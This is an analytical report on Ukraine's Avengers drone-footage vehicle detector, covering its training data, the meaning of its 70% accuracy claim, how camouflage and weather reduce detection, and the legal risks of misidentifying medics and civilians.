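The volunteers who began Avengers in 2022 trained its first models on video from fixed cameras along Ukrainian highways, where Russian columns were driving past. Those models became much less useful after the Russian army withdrew from northern Ukraine and its vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. Drone footage showed the same vehicles from other angles, at other sizes and at varying resolution, so the team had to build a new training dataset.

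According to CSIS, the ministry did not have enough staff to label the footage, so volunteers and private companies helped. To keep their work consistent, the team wrote rules that covered matters such as resolution, season and the technical data attached to each video. It also created a validation set of test pictures that do not appear in the training data. For a given Russian tank, this set includes pictures of it in other paint colours, in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Testing on new pictures is essential because a network can score very well on pictures it has effectively memorised.

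In Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Defence Tech Ecosystem*, the ministry calls the result the world's largest manually labelled dataset of enemy military hardware. It now contains 5 million frames. The ministry says it adds new data continuously, mostly from DELTA, but doesn't say how many frames it adds a day or how many people label them. If one frame takes 30 seconds to label, labelling 5 million would take more than twenty people a year of full-time work.

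Five million frames would last only about 56 hours as ordinary video. That matters less than how many different vehicles, places and seasons the frames cover, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and labelling all of them would teach the network little. The ministry has not published a breakdown of what the frames cover.

OCHI, the non-profit video system, has far more raw footage. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored 2 million hours since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. He called the footage "food for the AI". Somebody has to label at least part of it before a detector can learn from it to distinguish a tank from a truck. OCHI and Avengers are separate systems, and it is not public whether the ministry's training data includes OCHI's video.

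Ritters put the size of the data portal that Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026 at more than 2 million hours, or 228 years, growing by over five terabytes a day. Dmitriev had given the same figures for OCHI eighteen months earlier, and OCHI should have grown by roughly another million hours since then. Ritters may well have used an old figure for a different archive, so the five terabytes a day are a poor guide to how much video the army's own servers carry.

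Developers disagree on how much the quantity of training data matters. A developer who goes by "Walrus" and builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than the quality of the model. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works in Ukraine, credited his system's performance partly to training on "millions" of videos. Both can be right, because a large collection helps by adding variety, but ten thousand more pictures of tanks in open fields do little to help the software recognize a tank under trees.

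Training data goes out of date when the enemy changes how its vehicles look. In 2026 Russian forces began painting bright stripes on supply vehicles to confuse Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a striped truck no longer resembles the pictures in the training data. Retraining the software on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles solves this, but the Russians can then change the pattern. Paint is cheaper than thousands of labelled pictures, but each pattern works for only a short time, and the side that collects and labels new footage faster has the advantage.

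### Who may use the data

The Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers platforms give outside developers access to official data. Tsvok named them as the main channels in LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026).

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir and focuses at first on enemy drones in flight. The Dataroom has little to do with tanks and trucks so far. Its ordinary and thermal pictures of Shahed attack drones are meant for interceptors. Ukrainian developers can use it after a security check, and more than 100 companies had access by June 2026, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

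Avengers Labs, the platform that matters for reconnaissance images, holds the 5 million frames. Applicants must not have Russian owners or managers, own a business in Russia, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. In September 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* reported that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform. Three products that companies had tested there were already in use at the front.

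Foreign access to Ukraine's battlefield data has come more slowly than the headlines suggested. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported the opening in March. Britain, the first foreign state to join, signed its agreement on 24 August, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). In late September the British defence ministry was still inviting up to a dozen companies to apply. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Britain was also considering using the data for decision support.

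Users cannot download anything. They send their training program to the platform, which runs it on the footage. Livingstone reports that the ministry also removes identifying details and releases the data with a delay. These precautions protect soldiers whose positions appear in the videos, but as a result a company may be training on last season's camouflage, and its engineers may be unable to check the pictures for wrong labels.

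Some labelled footage is outside the ministry's control. The American company Enabled Intelligence offers more than 500,000 hours of it to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation*. The size of this collection is not evidence about the data used to train Avengers.

### How labels improve and how they go wrong

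Operators produce something close to training data whenever they log an object they have seen in VEZHA. Each entry has a picture and a category, and lacks only a box around the object. Entries are especially valuable when an operator changes "truck" to "tank", rejects a hay bale that the software detected by mistake, or marks a vehicle that it missed, because they show where the current model fails.

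Most of the data in Avengers Labs comes from DELTA, so the team probably uses such corrections. But no public source describes how the corrections reach the training data or whether an annotator checks them first.

That check matters because operators work under pressure and labelling images is not their main job. If an operator accepts a wrong label and moves on, the record looks the same as a confirmed one. If that record goes into the training data unchecked, the next model learns the mistake and makes it more often, and busy operators may accept it again. An ignored alert is just as hard to interpret, because the operator may have judged it false or may have been watching another feed.

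Missed objects harm the training data less visibly. If neither the software nor the operator marked a vehicle under a net, the saved frame treats that vehicle as background, and training then penalises the network for finding it. The collection can also become lopsided if the team mostly saves frames in which the software marked something, since the model then gets more examples of what it already finds. To avoid this, people need to search a random sample of footage from scratch, including flights on which the software found nothing.

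Random labelling errors do little harm in a large dataset because they largely cancel out, even if they affect 50,000 of 5 million frames (1%). But if annotators consistently mistook a certain type of covered truck for a rocket launcher, the network would learn to make the same mistake. A validation set labelled by the same people under the same misunderstanding would not expose the problem, but close-up video from attack drones could, since it often shows what the object really was.

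### Why rare categories suffer

Training reduces the total error over all examples, so common objects have the most influence on what the network learns. If a collection has 500,000 boxes around tanks and 500 around ambulances, a network that labelled every ambulance a truck but made no other mistakes would still be right on about 99.9% of the boxes.

Developers can count each ambulance a thousand times in training, but the network then trains on the same 500 pictures repeatedly and may memorise them. Those pictures may also come from just a few flights, all in the same weather. CSIS mentions newer techniques that need fewer examples, and developers can also build a small separate model for a rare category. Both options still depend on someone deciding that the category is worth the work.

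For Avengers, that decision probably favours weapons. Yurii Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the platform prioritises data directly relevant to combat operations. This makes sense for an army short of annotators, but it gives low priority to objects that soldiers are not looking for, including rescue crews.

Rare categories are also the hardest to test. If the validation set contains 20 ambulances, each mistake changes the measured success rate by five percentage points. A model that gets 18 of them right could easily have a true success rate from about 70% to nearly 99%.

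## What an accuracy of 70 per cent means

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has published one success rate for the Avengers software, 70%. It first gave the figure in May 2025 and was still using it in August 2026, but it changed the wording in between. One version means that the software misses three vehicles in ten. Another could mean that three in ten of its alerts are wrong. Operators would need to search the images for missed vehicles in the first case and check the software's alerts in the second.

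### Recall, precision and false alarms

To score a detector, people first check a set of images by hand, so that they know which ones show enemy equipment. They then run the software on the same images and count four outcomes. A hit is an alert on an image with equipment, and a miss is such an image without an alert. A false alarm is an alert on an image with no enemy equipment, and a correct negative is such an image without an alert. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

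recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct negatives)

overall accuracy = (hits + correct negatives) ÷ all images

Recall is the share of targets in the images that the program finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Either figure is nearly meaningless without the other. A program that raised an alert on every image would have a recall of 100% but be useless, because the operator would still have to check every image. A program that raised one alert a day, on the most obvious tank at the front, could have a precision of 100% but be almost as useless, because it would miss nearly every other target.

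Overall accuracy is a measure of very little use to an army, because most reconnaissance images show no equipment. If 2% of the images show equipment, a program that never raises an alert is 98% accurate.

The software also raises a false alarm if it reports a Ukrainian truck as enemy equipment, even though it has found a real vehicle. The ministry has not explained how it scores such cases.

### How the wording changed

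In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wrote that Avengers "can identify 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams". This figure describes recall, meaning that the software finds seven out of ten vehicles in the footage. In a text for Digital State UA after the same London conference, the ministry wrote that Avengers can "recognize and classify" 70%. That is a stricter measure, because it would exclude a tank that the software detected but labelled as a truck.

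In October 2025 Defence Minister Denys Shmyhal announced "70% accuracy in detecting unique equipment units", according to Euromaidan Press. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon* reported this as "recognition accuracy reaches 70%", without mentioning unique units.

In these versions, Shmyhal was most likely repeating the figure from May in looser words, since he gave it with the same detection time of 2.2 seconds. "Accuracy" could also mean precision, so that 30% of alerts are false and the number of missed vehicles is unknown, or it could mean that the software gives the right label to 70% of the vehicles it detects. It can hardly mean overall accuracy, because software that was wrong about 30% of all images would do far worse than software that never raised an alert.

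If the word "unique" means that each vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in, the software succeeds by detecting the vehicle in any one frame, which is much easier than detecting it in every frame. Suppose a vehicle is in view for ten frames and the software has the same independent chance of detecting it in each. A chance of about 11% per frame would be enough to detect 70% of such vehicles at least once. Real frames are not independent, because a net that hides a tank in one frame usually hides it in the next, so the true figure per frame is probably a good deal higher. Still, detecting 70% of vehicles is different from detecting vehicles in 70% of frames, and the count by vehicle is more useful for reconnaissance.

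The newest official figure is from August 2026, when the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine wrote that the system "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time". The Ukrainian text, quoted in InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026), gives the same figure. This is recall again, but "targets" covers more than "vehicles and equipment". The ministry's list of targets in the training data includes infantry and drones in flight, which are both harder to see from above than a tank.

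The reported accuracy stayed at 70 per cent for fifteen months, while the software's task apparently grew to include night footage and perhaps people. The developers may have improved the software just enough to maintain the same accuracy on harder material, but it seems more likely that the ministry repeated an old, round figure. On 1 October 2026 UNITED24 Media was still citing the 2025 statement, in the past tense.

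None of these statements includes a false-alarm rate, a description of the test footage or the threshold the ministry used. It is also unclear what "all enemy targets" covers. Nobody knows how many vehicles were in the footage, so the total can only be the number people found when they checked it. If they found 900 of 1,000 vehicles and the software found 630 of those 900, the measured recall would be 70%. If the software also missed the 100 that the people overlooked, its true recall would be 63%.

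### A day of 50,000 images

The following example uses Kurier's figure, and all its other numbers are assumed for illustration. Of 50,000 images in a day, 1,000 show enemy equipment. The software has a recall of 70%, so it finds the equipment in 700 of these images and misses it in 300. The usefulness of its alerts then depends on its false-alarm rate for the other 49,000 images.

| Illustrative result | False-alarm rate of 1% | False-alarm rate of 0.1% |
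|---|---|---|
| Images with equipment found | 700 | 700 |
| Images with equipment missed | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms | 490 | 49 |
| Precision | 59% | 93% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.4% | 99.3% |

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software wrongly flags about one in every 100 images without equipment. About four in ten alerts are still wrong, because there are 49 times as many images without equipment as with it, and 1% of them amounts to hundreds of false alarms. The ministry's figure of 70% is consistent with both columns of the table.

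If Shmyhal's "accuracy" meant precision, 700 correct alerts would come with 300 false ones. That would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, which is possible, so the arithmetic does not rule this reading out.

Precision also depends on how much equipment there is to find. Suppose software with a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% searches a quiet part of the front, where only 100 of 50,000 images show equipment. It finds 70 of them and raises 499 false alarms, so only about one alert in eight is correct. During an offensive, with equipment in 10,000 of 50,000 images, the same software would have a precision of about 95%.

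Vehicles can be rare in aerial images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) cut aerial photographs of Utah into squares 14 metres across for *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*. Only 1,510 of the 270,557 squares in their test set contained a small vehicle, about one in 180. At that rate, the software in the example would have a precision of 28%. A drone image usually covers far more ground than one such square, so it is more likely to contain a vehicle, but most detectors search an image region by region and can raise a false alarm in any region.

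The example treats the 50,000 items as single images. They seem more likely to be video streams, for which the useful measure is false alarms per hour, not per image. An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames, so false alarms on 1% of them would mean 900 marked frames. The operator would get far fewer than 900 alerts, because many of those frames would show the same hay bale and the software can discard marks that flicker. But if Avengers searches 3,300 hour-long streams a day, even one false alarm per hour adds up to 3,300 a day.

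In 2024 the ministry reported 12,000 detections a week. If all of them were correct and recall was already 70%, the footage contained about 17,000 pieces of equipment a week, and Avengers missed about 5,000 of them. Some of these would have turned up later in another drone's video, and crews would have spotted others themselves.

### What moving the threshold does

The 70% figure applies to one threshold setting, which developers can raise or lower in a moment without retraining the model. Here is the same illustrative day at three threshold settings.

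| Threshold | Recall | Found | Missed | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 850 | 150 | 3% | 1,470 | 37% | 96.8% |
| Middle | 70% | 700 | 300 | 1% | 490 | 59% | 98.4% |
| High | 50% | 500 | 500 | 0.1% | 49 | 91% | 98.9% |

The low threshold gives the highest recall, while the high threshold gives the highest precision and overall accuracy. But at the high threshold the software misses half the equipment, so a developer who tuned it for overall accuracy would choose the setting that an army probably wants least.

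Going from the middle to the low threshold finds equipment in 150 more images and adds 980 false alarms. One person spending ten seconds on each false alarm could check them all in less than three hours. But live alerts arrive unevenly, while the operator is doing other things, and operators who see mostly false alarms may stop checking alerts carefully. The best threshold therefore depends on how many people are available and how much harm a missed vehicle could do. For example, finding an artillery piece within range of a village justifies more false alarms than finding an empty truck.

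A good threshold for one set of pictures may also be a poor one for another. Fang and colleagues used a detector to label synthetic training pictures automatically and tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. Lower thresholds produced more false labels, and higher ones left more cars unlabelled. The performance of the detectors trained on these pictures varied between datasets, and no threshold was consistently best.

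### Camouflage, night and unfamiliar places

Researchers mostly score detectors by average precision (AP). They lower the threshold step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps enough with the one a person drew. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 50%, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The mean over all categories is called mAP, and stricter versions also average over required overlaps from 50% to 95%. An mAP of 57 therefore does not mean that the software finds 57% of vehicles, and it is not directly comparable with the ministry's 70%. These scores are good for showing how much a detector's performance drops when conditions change.

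Camouflage can greatly reduce a detector's accuracy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), mainly from the Dutch research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. They had camouflaged test pictures for seven of the types, including the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2. For these seven, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 86.6 on uncamouflaged pictures and 56.8 on 303 camouflaged ones. Branches and other foliage reduced the score most, to 54.1, followed by nets, at 60.4. Multi-spectral covers, which change the vehicle's surface but leave its outline mostly intact, reduced it only to 75.4.

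The team then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. The better of two editing programs raised the detector's score on real camouflage to 69.9 and left its score on uncamouflaged vehicles about the same. Drawing black bars across the training pictures instead raised the camouflage score to 62.6, so almost half of the gain came from training the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles. The best version still scored much higher on uncamouflaged vehicles, at 87.7.

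These were close-up pictures taken from the ground, and the vehicle was usually clearly visible under its camouflage. The detector's main problem was identification, or telling similar types apart. Mistaking a netted T-90 for a Leopard 2 does no harm if a program only needs the category "tank". But camouflage seen from a drone can hide the whole vehicle, which this experiment hardly measured. The experiment is good evidence that camouflage causes errors in detectors trained without it, but the 30-point loss does not apply to Avengers.

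Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), also at TNO, used actual drone footage from thermal cameras, which matter most at night, in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained detectors on three public image collections and tested them on two others. The detectors only had to find vehicles, not classify them. They scored 50.8 mAP on the first test collection, which had a similar viewpoint to the training images, and 25.6 on the second.

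The second collection came from drones flying at 5 to 20 metres, whereas most of the training pictures were taken from 80 metres or more. The score was half as high even though vehicles looked larger, so the extra pixels evidently did not make up for the unfamiliar view. When the team also trained on artificial thermal pictures made from ordinary colour pictures from the new settings, the scores rose to 60.1 and 38.4. Real thermal pictures from the same settings would have helped more.

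A change of place can affect accuracy even when the camera's resolution and angle stay almost the same. Fang and colleagues, who work partly with a US Army laboratory, trained four common detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn in New Zealand and tested them in Utah. Each pixel covered 12.5 centimetres in both places, and the detectors had to find only small vehicles. They scored between 53 and 63 AP50. After the researchers added synthetic pictures in the style of Utah, they scored between 69 and 75.

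To make those pictures, the team only had to label each real Utah picture as containing a vehicle or not, without drawing boxes around the vehicles. Such labelling takes little effort, and an army could manage it even in wartime. Methods that used new pictures without any labels did worse. Three of them scored between 29 and 49, although the detector they were all built on had scored 53.1 without adaptation. General-purpose detectors, which accept any category a user types in, scored at most 18, so specialised training still made a large difference on aerial pictures.

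*Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, by Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), is closer to Avengers in subject but is a weaker test of difficult conditions. It is useful mainly because it reports both recall and precision. Its dataset has 1,700 drone images with about 4,100 labels in seven categories, including tanks, soldiers and artillery. The team made four altered copies of the dataset and trained a small, fast detector separately on each copy.

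| Altered version of the images | Recall | Precision | AP50, mean of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 67% | 73% | 60 |
| Simulated thermal | 62% | 75% | 68 |
| Simulated night vision | 66% | 71% | 70 |
| Light fog, blur and altered contrast | 56% | 62% | 69 |

The fog was mild, and the detector had trained on foggy pictures, yet it missed 44% of the objects and more than a third of its detections were wrong. The foggy version still ranks second of the four by AP50 alone, so software shouldn't be judged by a single summary score. The "thermal" and "night" results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real night flights, because the researchers made those images by recolouring ordinary photographs, and recoloured photographs contain no information about heat or darkness.

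*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) includes real drone images taken in bad weather. In dense fog, vehicles seen from high up blurred into the background, and the detectors marked things that were not there. In a scene with both snow and fog, every method tested missed the buses because the snow on them changed their appearance too much. These few example pictures don't establish an error rate, but snow on a bus roof is a fair stand-in for snow on an army truck.

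Small objects are also hard to recognise, especially with cheap cameras. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. He was describing the drones' onboard guidance software. Avengers often analyses footage from better cameras, but also from much greater distances.

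### The official claims about fog, snow and camouflage

The ministry claims in its text for Digital State UA that Avengers "can detect camouflaged vehicles even in fog, snow, or low light". In September 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had already written that continued training was improving detection in difficult settings, and gave camouflaged tanks as an example.

There are good reasons to take this seriously. The experiments show that detectors lose the most accuracy on things absent from their training pictures, and the Avengers team trains on footage from the same war in which its software is used. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, Yurii Myronenko said in autumn 2025 that the dataset was growing by thousands of videos a day, which a dedicated team of specialists was labelling. The Ukrainian team has footage of real nets and snow, whereas Stein's group had to invent its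 camouflage. The Ukrainian test pictures also include vehicles in bushes and under anti-drone nets.

But the word "can" makes this a weak claim, since it would be true if the software had found a single netted tank in fog. The studies suggest that training on difficult conditions recovers only part of the lost accuracy, and an overall figure of 70% could easily hide the remaining gap. For example, if 80% of the vehicles in the test footage were in clear view, and the software found 78% of those but only 38% of the ones in fog or under nets, its overall accuracy would be 70%.

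If the system is worse at finding hidden vehicles, that would matter most for the ones an army most wants to find, because crews hide a rocket launcher more carefully than a supply truck. The ministry could clear this up by publishing separate recall figures for snow, fog, night and camouflage, along with the number of false alarms per hour in each. It might reasonably object that these figures would show the Russian army which kind of camouflage works best, but that objection does not apply to an overall false-alarm rate.

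### Software against tired analysts

The ministry responds to doubts about machine errors by saying that tired people also make errors, and that the software reduces them. This is plausible, because a program searches footage the same way in the last hour of a night shift as in the first, and few people can do that when the footage shows empty fields.

However, the ministry has published no comparison that supports the claim. It also says that AI saves analysts up to 90% of their time, and RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу* repeats this figure. The figure measures speed, and it would be even higher if analysts accepted every box without checking it.

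Without Avengers, nobody would search many of the video streams except the drone crews, who are busy flying. For those streams, a recall of 70%, or even 40%, is a clear gain as long as somebody has time to check the alerts. The claim about fatigue, by contrast, compares the software with an analyst who is watching the video, so testing it requires analysts who work without the software.

The ministry could randomly assign analysts to search recorded footage with or without Avengers, and also run Avengers alone. The analysts would need to work a full shift, since a half-hour test would not tire them. The footage should include empty flights in their usual proportion, because people who find a tank every few minutes stay alert. The organisers could use close-up video from attack drones or later flights over the same ground to establish what was really there, so that they would not have to rely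 on the judgements being tested.

The organisers would then compare recall and false alarms hour by hour. The official claim would hold up if the unaided analysts missed more vehicles as the shift went on, while those using Avengers neither missed more nor raised more false alarms. The organisers should also count separately the vehicles that Avengers missed. If the analysts using Avengers found fewer of these than the unaided analysts did, part of the benefit would be lost.

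An analyst and the software can make up for each other's misses only if they miss different vehicles. If each finds 70% of the vehicles and their misses are unrelated, together they find 91%. If both miss the same well-hidden vehicles, together they still find 70%, and the software saves time but finds nothing the analyst would have missed.

Such a test would usually need only about 300 vehicles per group to tell a recall of 70% from one of 80%, though it would need more if many of the vehicles came from the same few flights. Avengers searches more than 100,000 streams a month, so the organisers would have plenty of footage, but they might find it harder to spare analysts for a few shifts.

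## Misidentified vehicles, civilians and rescue crews

The army loses a chance to attack a tank when the software misses it, but a misidentification by the software or an operator may waste a drone, destroy a Ukrainian vehicle or kill a medic. An overall success rate counts these mistakes equally, even though an army could accept a 5% error rate for one and find it far too high for another.

### Decoys, friendly vehicles and civilian vehicles

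Mistaking a decoy for a weapon usually wastes only money and time. In 2022 Ukrainian forces set up wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. An attack drone is much cheaper than a cruise missile, but the attack may reveal the drone crew's position, and the real launcher survives. Decoy builders copy the shape of launchers, so better training on that shape does not solve the problem. A cold engine, a lack of tracks in the mud or days without movement are better clues.

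Mistaking a Ukrainian vehicle for a Russian one can kill Ukrainian soldiers. Both armies use T-72 tanks and MT-LB carriers, and Ukraine has put captured Russian vehicles back into service. A detector trained on "enemy tanks" has therefore mostly learned to recognize certain models, which either army may be using. Painted markings help tell the two sides apart, but mud and nets often cover them. New York Times reporters in a Ukrainian command post saw orange frames marking objects that could be friend or foe, which is a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. The DELTA map is often more reliable than the image for identifying a vehicle's side, provided that it shows the current positions of Ukrainian units.

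Civilian vehicles are difficult to classify because both soldiers and civilians drive them. Russian troops travel in ordinary vans and cars and on motorcycles, so the label "civilian car" doesn't show who is inside. Civilians near the front also fit their vehicles with equipment that looks military. *Footage reveals Russian drone strike on marked medical convoy*, by CIR, a group that verifies war footage, also describes an attack on a van in the Kherson region that was probably evacuating civilians. Two Russian FPV drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through the onboard camera, hit the van. It carried jamming equipment, and one of the people inside wore body armour. Pro-Russian Telegram channels often present such equipment as proof of military activity. CIR attributes the growing use of jammers on humanitarian vehicles to the growing danger from drones, but the jammers also make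 these vehicles look more like military targets.

### Why medics no longer look like medics

Kurier's "rescue crew" could mean military medics, civilian ambulance staff or firefighters. Ukrainian software mostly searches the Russian side of the front, so its mistakes would mainly endanger Russian medics and wounded soldiers, and civilians living near the front or under occupation. Most of the public evidence, however, is about Russian attacks on Ukrainian crews.

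According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, Ukraine's Health Ministry has counted at least 443 emergency medical vehicles destroyed or damaged since the start of the full-scale invasion. By August 2024 the World Health Organization had confirmed 1,940 attacks on health facilities, vehicles and workers in Ukraine, the most it had ever documented in a humanitarian emergency. In Bilenke, south of Zaporizhzhia, an FPV drone hit a clearly marked ambulance outside a medical centre. Another destroyed a Ukrainian Red Cross vehicle in Vilniansk while its volunteers were giving first aid nearby. *Three ambulances hit, a woman killed at home* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russian drones hit three ambulances in Kramatorsk during 25 minutes of attacks in October 2026. Investigators are treating the strikes as war crimes.

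Ukrainian officials and medics say that many such attacks are deliberate. The State Emergency Service, which runs the fire and rescue crews, accused Russia of knowingly aiming drones at unarmed rescuers, according to RBC-Ukraine. If that is right, the attackers did not misidentify their targets. The strikes are still relevant to image classification because they have changed how rescue crews look from the air.

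Most medics now wear camouflage "indistinguishable from combat units", according to *Medical Evacuation Operations in Ukraine* by Simon Olsen, a journalist who accompanied evacuation teams between June 2023 and August 2024. Crews have repainted their ambulances in military green or camouflage patterns and park them under nets. Staff at some organisations, including Doctors Without Borders, still wear ordinary medical clothing on principle. A Ukrainian medic named Andrii told VICE that his team stopped using red crosses after a series of targeted killings early in the war, because the marking makes a medic "a primary target".

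Russian medics describe the same practice. In TASS's *Ukraine targets medics and journalists as priorities*, a Russian military doctor with the call sign "Santa" said his colleagues' patches have to blend in with their uniforms and that evacuation vehicles carry no identifying marks. In July 2026 the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta quoted an evacuation medic who said Ukrainian drones had twice tried to destroy his vehicle. In December the state outlet RT reported that regional health officials had accused Ukraine of hitting an ambulance with a drone in the Zaporizhzhia region.

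Russian state media have an interest in making such accusations, and Santa could not know what Ukrainian drone pilots intended. His description of his own side's vehicles is more credible because it matches what Ukrainian medics do for the same reason. It also matters more here, because the Ukrainian software has to classify those vehicles.

None of these accounts traces a strike to Ukrainian image software. People on the ground see the drone that attacks them but not the alert or label that may have led to the attack. That evidence would be in DELTA's records, which the army does not publish, so press reports do not reliably show how often the software contributes to a mistake.

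### What the camera cannot show

A good enough picture shows that a vehicle is a tank, whatever its crew is doing. A group of people beside a vehicle is harder to classify, because the picture shows only their shape and movement, while whether they are an assault team or a medical team depends on their orders and what they do next.

Even the visible clues are small. If each pixel covers 20 centimetres, a red cross one metre wide on an ambulance roof is five pixels across, and a medic's armband is less than one. A stretcher is about ten pixels long and three wide, and looks much like an ammunition crate carried by two soldiers. Evacuations from the most forward collection points take place mainly at night, according to Olsen. A thermal camera barely shows an emblem in ordinary paint, because the paint is about as warm as the metal around it.

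An observer can learn more from behaviour. Andrii told VICE that Russian forces know to expect medical vehicles after heavy shelling and watch for people jumping out with medical backpacks. An observer can therefore sometimes recognise a medical team by what happens over several minutes. But software that analyses a few seconds of video would detect only a car stopping and people running, which is also how infantry arrive.

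Developers would also struggle to get reliably labelled training images. An annotator can label a tank with confidence, but would have to guess the role of six people in camouflage unless later footage or other intelligence established it. If annotators labelled every such group "infantry", a test set labelled the same way could not reveal the errors.

Finally, a vehicle's role can change within minutes. A carrier may take soldiers forward and bring the wounded back. The label "tank" stays correct, but "combat unit" or "rescue crew" can be out of date before an attack drone arrives. A DELTA entry that keeps such a role label without a time limit could mislead a strike crew, even if the label was correct at first.

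### Whom the law protects

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, a rule called distinction. Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that both Ukraine and Russia have ratified, sets out this rule and adds detailed rules on medical care. *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (Gillard, 2026) explains how these rules work and where lawyers disagree.

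Medical personnel are people whom a party to the conflict has assigned to medical work or to running medical facilities and transports. The assignment can be temporary, but they may do no other work while it lasts. Military medics belong to the armed forces, so the enemy could lawfully attack them if they did not have special protection as medical personnel. They may carry small arms to defend themselves and their patients, so a rifle in a drone image does not show that someone is a fighter. A volunteer doctor without such an assignment has no special medical protection but is still a civilian, so the enemy may not attack them either.

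Any military or civilian vehicle can be a medical transport if an authority of one of the parties to the conflict controls it and has assigned it exclusively to medical transport. It may carry only the wounded and sick, medical personnel, equipment and supplies.

The wounded are separately protected from attack. Under the Protocol, anyone who needs medical care and refrains from hostile acts counts as wounded or sick, even if the injury is not severe. A soldier who keeps shooting after being hit does not qualify until he stops.

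Firefighters and other civilian rescuers are usually protected as civilians, and the Protocol has separate rules for civil defence organisations. Their protection does not depend on whether they treat patients.

An attack on a nearby military objective may still lawfully harm medics or patients if the attacker has taken feasible precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree on whether harm to wounded soldiers counts in that comparison. Gillard writes that they agree that an attacker must at least take feasible precautions to minimise such harm.

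Medics and medical transports can also lose their special protection. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes Rule 25 from the list of customary rules compiled by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which medics lose it if they commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside their humanitarian function. Examples include carrying ammunition or able-bodied fighters, and passing on enemy troop positions. Treating a wounded soldier so that he can fight again does not count, because it is part of their function.

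According to the ICRC (2025), protection ends only after the enemy has warned the medics and they have ignored the warning. Gillard treats this requirement as settled for facilities and vehicles, but says that it has been suggested by analogy for medical personnel and that military manuals differ on this. A drone crew has few practical ways to warn a moving vehicle, so a suspicious image alone would rarely be enough to justify an attack on a known ambulance.

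Even then, losing special protection does not automatically make something a lawful target. *When loss of protection does not permit attack*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, distinguishes the harmful acts that end special protection from the stricter test for a military objective. A civilian ambulance that has lost its special protection is still a civilian object, so an attacker must also show that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A military medic who loses special protection has no civilian status and becomes a lawful target again.

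Drone images often leave doubt about who someone is. If it is unclear whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A similar rule covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. The Protocol does not define how much doubt is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the Galić case about the siege of Sarajevo, asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information available, that the person was a combatant. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

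A confidence score of 0.95 for "truck" is based on the vehicle's shape. It does not measure legal doubt, which may be about who is driving the vehicle and why.

The presumption of civilian status also does little to protect a military medic. A person in a Russian uniform at the front is clearly a soldier, and the Protocol has no equally explicit presumption that a soldier might be a medic. The attacker must still verify that the target does not have special protection, so the medic's safety depends on how thorough that check is.

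### Four hard cases

The vehicles that take Ukrainian casualties from the place of injury to the first collection point include American M113 and Stryker armoured vehicles, according to Olsen. Russian forces can use the MT-LB in the same way. Armour does not affect a vehicle's legal status, since military vehicles can be medical transports. A carrier that takes infantry forward and returns with the wounded is a military objective on the way out. On the way back, it is a medical transport only if the army has assigned it exclusively to that task for the journey and it carries no unhurt soldiers. A drone may film the same closed hull on both journeys, so software that correctly labels it "armoured carrier" does not show whether it is a medical transport at the time.

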